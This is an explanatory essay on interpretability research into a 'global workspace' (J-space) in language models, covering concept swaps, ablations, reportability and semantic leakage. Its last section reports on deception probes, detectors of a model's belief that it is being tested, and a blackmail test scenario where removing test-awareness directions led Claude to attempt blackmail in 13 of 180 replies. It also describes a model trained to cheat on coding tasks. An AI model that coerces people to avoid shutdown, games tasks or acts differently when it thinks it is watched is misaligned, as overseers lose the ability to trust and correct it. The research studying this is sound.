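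An experiment on implied concepts suggests that models use at least part of the same representation to avoid a concept as to name it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model 63 descriptions that imply France without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the range where the lens is informative hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. The model therefore relied on the direction that makes "France" easier to say in order to avoid saying it.

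The researchers who built the benchmark counted a stored task as control. They replied that a model might be able to think about bread, or think hard about it, without being able to set the intensity to an exact level, and they agreed that testing this would take more fine-grained tasks. They also compared the ability to the control that some models show over their written reasoning when told to rephrase it. A test could require a model to use such control unprompted while pursuing another goal, but they thought this would measure the model's propensity to use it more than its capability.

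This reply defends the benchmark's name more than the interpretation of a low reading. In the published version, Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that control may have moved into forms their activation comparisons do not capture, such as J-space. To test the objection, a researcher could train a classifier on prompts that forbid various concepts and see whether it can identify a new forbidden concept from the copied tokens alone. If it can, a low reading on the usual concept vector would mean that the model represents the concept differently, not that the concept is absent.

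## Whether an active concept is used, reportable or neither

A low reading for a concept can mean that the model represents it in some other way. Even a high reading does not show what the model does with the concept. A concept is *decodable* if some method can read it from the activations. The model *uses* the concept if changing it in the activations would change what the model writes. The concept is *reportable* if the model could name it when asked. Use and reportability depend on the task as well as the activation, so a model can use a concept to answer one question about a text but not another.

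| Case | Decodable | Used | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The German neuron in a small Pythia model, early in training | Yes | Hardly | Not tested |
| The width of a line, while the model wraps text | Yes | Yes | Only once a question calls for it |
| The language of a Spanish passage, while the model continues it | Yes | Not in its reportable form | Yes |
| The same language, when the model has to name an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

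### Why a reading cannot show use

Suppose an activation contains the same quantity $z$ twice, along two perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1:

$$h = z\,a + z\,b$$

Suppose $h$ holds two copies of $z$, one along $a$ and one along $b$, and later layers read only $b$. A probe along $a$ still recovers $z$, since $a\cdot h = z$. The two readings are equal on every text, so a model that reads $a$ behaves identically to one that reads $b$. Removing the component along $a$ can distinguish them. If the output stays the same, the model was not relying on that copy.

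Behaviour alone sometimes shows that a model uses a piece of information. For example, a model that breaks its lines at the right column must have something equivalent to a count of characters. But we can't tell from the line breaks which direction represents the count.

Interventions can mislead too. Removing one representation of a concept changes little if the model has another copy, as probably happened with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model. Later layers may also recompute the concept from the remaining information. Pushing the activations far enough in any direction damages the output, so a change is weak evidence that the model uses a concept unless an equally large push towards an unrelated concept has less effect.

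The intervention that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies on most is a swap. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for a source concept and a target concept. The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the amounts of the two directions that together best fit the activation:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

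Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If the activation contained a lot of "spider" and almost no "ant", it now contains a lot of "ant" and almost no "spider". The swap changes nothing outside those two directions. If neither concept was active, both amounts are near zero and the swap does almost nothing.

On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had the answer. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained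 a little "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

Failed swaps are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps on simple facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, for instance replacing "France" with "China" in questions about the capital, the language and the continent. The model gave the right new answer in 76 cases. Swaps worked in 42 of the 48 cases with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. They were more likely to work when the source concept had been strongly active. A failed swap of "seven" is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using that concept.

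### What the model can name

Gurnee and colleagues tested reportability by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it with "Rugby", the model named rugby. They ran the same test on 14 categories and compared what different parts of a concept's representation could do.

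| What they swapped | New concept among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The result in the first row nearly follows from the definition, because a J-lens direction is the one that tends to make the model say the word. The contrast between the other two rows is more informative, because the remainder holds about 93% of the concept vector's variance and Gurnee and colleagues scaled both changes to the same size. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-lens readings at their normal values, so that later layers could not restore the concept in a form the model could say.

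A similar test on unspoken intermediate steps is harder to dismiss as circular, because the model never says the intermediate word. The test used 90 prompts and a probe for the intermediate word. Swapping the probe's J-space component changed the final answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest of the probe changed it in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when the J-space readings were held fixed. So in these prompts, the model mostly reasons with the same form of a concept that it can name.

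A concept can be reportable without the model being about to say it. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. In most trials, the model named the planted word where the reply called for it. It did not say the word earlier in the reply.

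To report a concept, a model also needs a way to copy it from the position where it is active to the position where the model answers. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most faithfully copy J-space content between positions. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which the model reported planted words from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. With the copying heads off, the model still predicted ordinary text almost as before. Its first choice of next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

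The format in which a model stores information can prevent it from reporting that information, just as a missing connection can. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model stores a person's name or traits in one form while the text discusses that person and in another after the text moves on. Both forms contained the information, but the model could use only the first to answer direct questions.

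Even when a model correctly reports an active concept, the report does not explain how the model reached its answer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall that when researchers asked a model how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with the method the researchers found inside it. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of the information their brain makes available to many of its specialised systems at once. They compare the model to people who sincerely give wrong reasons for their own choices, but add that there is still little evidence of such a gap between explanation and actual process in the J-space.

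### A passage in Spanish

Use and reportability separate most clearly in an experiment with eight short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task on each passage, and swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space across the question's tokens.

| Task on a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
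|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The two middle questions are examples of tasks that require the model to work something out from the language. When the model had to name the language or work something out from it, the answer followed the swap on essentially every trial. In the last row, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, and the model still detected it.

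The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, but during the continuation it was available and made no difference. The readings alone therefore could not show whether the model was using it.

With only eight passages, even a result that holds for all of them is compatible with a true rate of about 63%, the lower end of a 95% interval. The unchanged continuation is also limited evidence, because the swap covered only the question and the model could still recognize Spanish from the words of the passage. But the same words were available when the model had to name the language, and there its answer followed the swap despite the evidence of the whole passage. The experiment establishes that the two tasks draw on different representations of the same fact.

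### Line widths and parts of speech

The concept in the language test was reportable in every task, whereas the width of a line of text was reportable only in some. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 passages broken into lines of roughly equal length and asked for one of three things. Their swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Normal result | After the swap |
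|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with the same line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right column | Same breaks |
| Say how wide the lines are | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The figures come from one passage, but the pattern held across all 11. The first-letter question is the most informative because the model's answer contains no number. Even so, the J-lens picked up numbers more often there than when the model had to state the width. It should have picked them up less often if it only detected words the model was getting ready to say. This suggests that the model puts the count into words internally to do something new with it.

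The swap left the line breaks in the top row unchanged, but they fall in about the right place, so the model must track the width with a count in some form. No numbers were active in the J-space during this task, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The result shows that the count that governs the line breaks lies outside the directions for number words.

Grammatical properties behave similarly. The label "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when a question about parts of speech came before the passage. The word "past" appeared when Gurnee and colleagues asked when the events took place, but never when the model had to continue the story in the past tense. They found the same for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", while the name of the dialect appeared rarely or never in the readings. In every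 case the next word fit the property, so the model was using the information, but whether that information was also in a form the model could name depended on the question.

All the methods for finding topical activation depend on a choice of format. If a researcher looks for "British" in the J-lens and doesn't find it, the model may still be using the dialect to choose every spelling. A linear probe would probably find the dialect, but would not show that the model could report it.

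### Predictions that depend on an inferred topic

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that ordinary continuation of a text does rely on the J-space, although so far it has seemed not to. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens directions, over a band of layers. To avoid simply deleting the next word, they left in place any direction whose token was among the ten most likely outputs at that point.

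The ablation changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary documents than on questions that need several steps of reasoning, where its heaviest version brought accuracy close to zero. But some predictions on ordinary documents did change, and an estimate of the topic should help with the examples Gurnee and colleagues show. The right continuation depended on what a clinical paper was about, the historical setting of a speech, the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, or whether a text treated an imaging technique as medicine or as physics. The ablated directions often corresponded to words related to the missing fact. Without them, the model still wrote fluently, but it chose a word that would suit texts in general instead of the specific text it was given.

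The researchers reconcile the two results by distinguishing automatic from flexible processing. On their account, a practised skill such as continuing in Spanish has its own machinery, which never needs the fact in a shared format. The model uses the J-space when it has to assemble an abstract description of the context and make it available to whichever computation the current text requires, which is necessary for only a few next words.

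The small average effect on ordinary text fits this account, but it would also fit a model that relied on the J-space for topic everywhere. The probability of most words, like "the", barely depends on the topic, so deleting the topic entirely would leave most predictions intact. Measuring how much a model relies on the J-space for topic would require scoring the ablation only at positions where the topic matters. The published examples show such positions but don't give a rate.

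The amount of evidence left in the text after a concept is deleted may also explain some of the contrast. In a Spanish passage, every nearby word shows which language comes next, whereas the subject of a clinical paper may be clear only from a few words many lines back. A model could use the J-space for both the language and the subject, but visibly depend on it only for the subject. Swapping concepts would be a better test here than deleting them. If replacing one disease with another in the J-space made the model continue the paper as though it were about the second disease, the topic would be causing the continuation, just as "Spanish" caused the choice of author.

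The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks is also hard to define. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be called automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. That definition is usable, but it makes "automatic tasks do not need the J-space" true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it. They also say they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

In their own tests on 14 tasks, heavy ablation of the J-space hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a passage. It pushed Sonnet 4.5 well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summarisation, analogies, sonnets and TriviaQA, a quiz that largely tests knowledge of facts. Yet Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple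 facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The exam results support that claim, but the TriviaQA results do not. The tasks that suffered most also require the model to produce the answer itself instead of choosing or copying one. The ablation spared words the model was about to say, but may have deleted words it was preparing for a few tokens later, so some of the damage could be to planning what to write and not to reasoning about the context.

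A result on arithmetic does favour the researchers' interpretation. On school maths problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to give the answer directly. Written steps would reduce the need for an internal store of intermediate results.

### What Dehaene and Naccache object to

Dehaene and Naccache accept the selectivity tests. They think the division between flexible and automatic tasks closely parallels the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people, and they single out the line-width result as a neat example of the same information moving from one to the other on demand. Their reservations are about whether the J-space works like the workspace in a brain.

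The first concerns what Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. In the brain, a faint stimulus stays within a few specialised circuits until it crosses a threshold, and then activity spreads suddenly and widely. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers this spread and sometimes does not, with few intermediate cases. They found no such all-or-none transition in the draft they first read. This matters for reading activations because an all-or-none transition would make a topic either reportable or not at a given token, whereas with a gradual one the researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as the top 25 words in the J-lens.

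In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, inside sentences such as one about a country somebody's sister wants to visit. Across 16 pairs and 40 sentences, the activations in early layers followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two as the proportions changed. In the middle layers, this was true even for most of the evenly blended inputs. The abrupt switch looks like ignition, but it isn't unique to reportable content, because the part of the activation outside the J-space also split between the two countries, though somewhat later and less sharply.

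Capacity was another worry, because an estimated 25 or so J-lens directions are active at once, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the corresponding words were facets of one idea. The later word-list experiment supports them, since only about six unrelated words were present at a time. They still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They also point out that the J-space shares its units with everything else in the activation, whereas they would expect a brain to have dedicated neurons, but they regard this as a matter of implementation. They count it as a key difference that a transformer has no loops to sustain a thought within a single pass, although the succession of layers and the model's rereading of its own output may partly make up for this.

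All these tests used Claude models, whose weights are not public. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model as part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

### When a mentioned concept changes an unrelated answer

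A concept can also affect the output when it shouldn't, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called semantic leakage. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, they gave models pairs of prompts that differed in one irrelevant detail. When told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, a model wrote that he was a school bus driver.

To measure it, they compared the continuation with the detail to a continuation of the same prompt without it, and computed how similar in meaning each was to the detail. If $s_i$ is the similarity with the detail in the prompt and $s_i^0$ the similarity without it, the leak rate over $N$ pairs is

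$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_i^0] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_i^0]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that ignored the detail would score about 50. All 13 models they tested leaked significantly. The rate counts how often the continuation leans towards the detail, so a slight lean counts as much as a school bus. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may not carry over to current ones.

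One would expect leakage from a model that has learned to estimate topics from text. Writers seldom mention that a character likes yellow unless it will matter, so a mention of yellow makes yellow things more likely later in the text. The model applies this pattern to a question where the detail should be irrelevant. The experiment doesn't involve activations, so it can't show whether the leakage depends on the J-space. To test this, researchers could remove the J-lens direction for "yellow" and check whether the model gives the man a different job.

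Because of leakage, the absence of a flower feature in the Ember test would not prove that mentioning flowers had no effect. The instruction could still have changed which facts about the Eiffel Tower the model chose, even if no flower feature appeared on the screen and the answer didn't mention flowers.

### A text about deception or a deceptive model

Many researchers would like to detect deception from a model's activations, but topical activation can cause false alarms. A feature for deception may be active because the model is misleading someone, or because it is summarising a novel about a con man. Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that a model uses the same directions for an emotion whether the emotion belongs to the user, a character or the assistant itself. If deception works the same way, researchers cannot tell from the direction alone who is deceiving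 whom.

In a test scenario about blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As it read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail", and just before its reply it showed "threatening" and "murder". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 replies, so an alarm that treated these readings as a sign of imminent blackmail would have been wrong all 180 times. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as the model considering coercion. The readings would also fit a model that was just understanding the emails, because any careful reader of emails about a secret affair and a threat would think of leverage.

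The published error rate of a deception probe can understate how often it flags honest text about deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and set the threshold so that they flagged 1% of ordinary chats. The probes then caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. The ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so the 1% measures only false alarms on unrelated subjects. Honest conversations about fraud could set off the probes far more often.

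Even if a detector's false-positive rate really is 1%, most of its alarms can be wrong when what it looks for is rare. In about 94,000 positions from automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, a natural language autoencoder flagged 198 as showing an unspoken belief that the situation was a test. If all 198 flags were right, a detector that caught 95% of such cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 188 correct alarms and 938 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

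Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to build a simple detector for the same belief. The detector takes the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". Given one position that the autoencoder had flagged and one it had not, the detector ranked the flagged one higher about 85% of the time. Because the autoencoder can also be wrong, this figure measures how well the two methods agree more than how accurate the detector is.

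Gurnee and colleagues compared 16 sets of test transcripts with real use and found considerable overlap. Twelve of the sets scored higher on average than real coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than real conversations. They acknowledge a likely source of false alarms, since "fictional" may be active when someone is discussing a novel. They propose having a language model read each flagged passage and discard such cases. That would remove the most obvious errors, but the text alone doesn't show whether a model reading a novel also represents its own situation as a test.

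This detector subtracts the readings for unrelated words, which corrects for a general rise in all readings but not for the effect of the topic. Keeping the topic the same is a stronger control. For 11 sets of test prompts, the researchers rewrote each prompt to look like real use without changing the task. The detector's average score fell in all 11 sets, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. The task's subject cannot explain the fall because the task stayed the same, but the rewriting may also have removed words that suggested fiction.

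A test can also keep the topic of conflict fixed and vary whose conflict it is. When the researchers made a model endorse an option it had rejected, words such as "false", "despite" and "although" became prominent in the J-lens. The same happened when the model attributed an absurd preference to someone else, such as a campaigner against high living costs who wants higher food prices, and when it stated a plain factual error. Only "BUT" in capitals was much stronger for the model's own preferences. A detector built from all the conflict words would have flagged an inner objection in all of these cases.

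Interventions are the most direct check on whether a model uses an active concept. In the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were also active, but they could have reflected the contrived emails without influencing what the model did. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty such words. The share of replies in which the model openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 replies, up from none. So the model had been using the belief that the scenario was staged, although it still refused on ethical grounds in most replies after the removal.

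The same approach helped with an SAE feature whose J-lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The texts that activated it most were technical prose, about neutron capture or the expansion of the universe, and many were hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Without the J-lens words, a researcher would naturally have called it a feature for scientific writing. When the feature was suppressed in the blackmail scenario, the number of replies that called the scenario a test fell from 28 in 50 to 10 in 50.

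Comparing a suspect model with a clean one on the same prompts can also rule out the prompt's topic as the reason a concept is active, but not the topic of the training data. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens at the start of the reply. A clean version of the model showed almost none, so the requests themselves were not the cause. But the words were already common after the first stage of training, when the model had only read documents describing ways of cheating and had not yet been taught to cheat by reinforcement learning. At that stage, "fake" might have reflected an intention, or just an association between programming tasks and texts about cheating on them. To separate the two, researchers could run the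 same test on a model trained on documents that describe the same tricks as mistakes to avoid, after confirming that it writes honest code.
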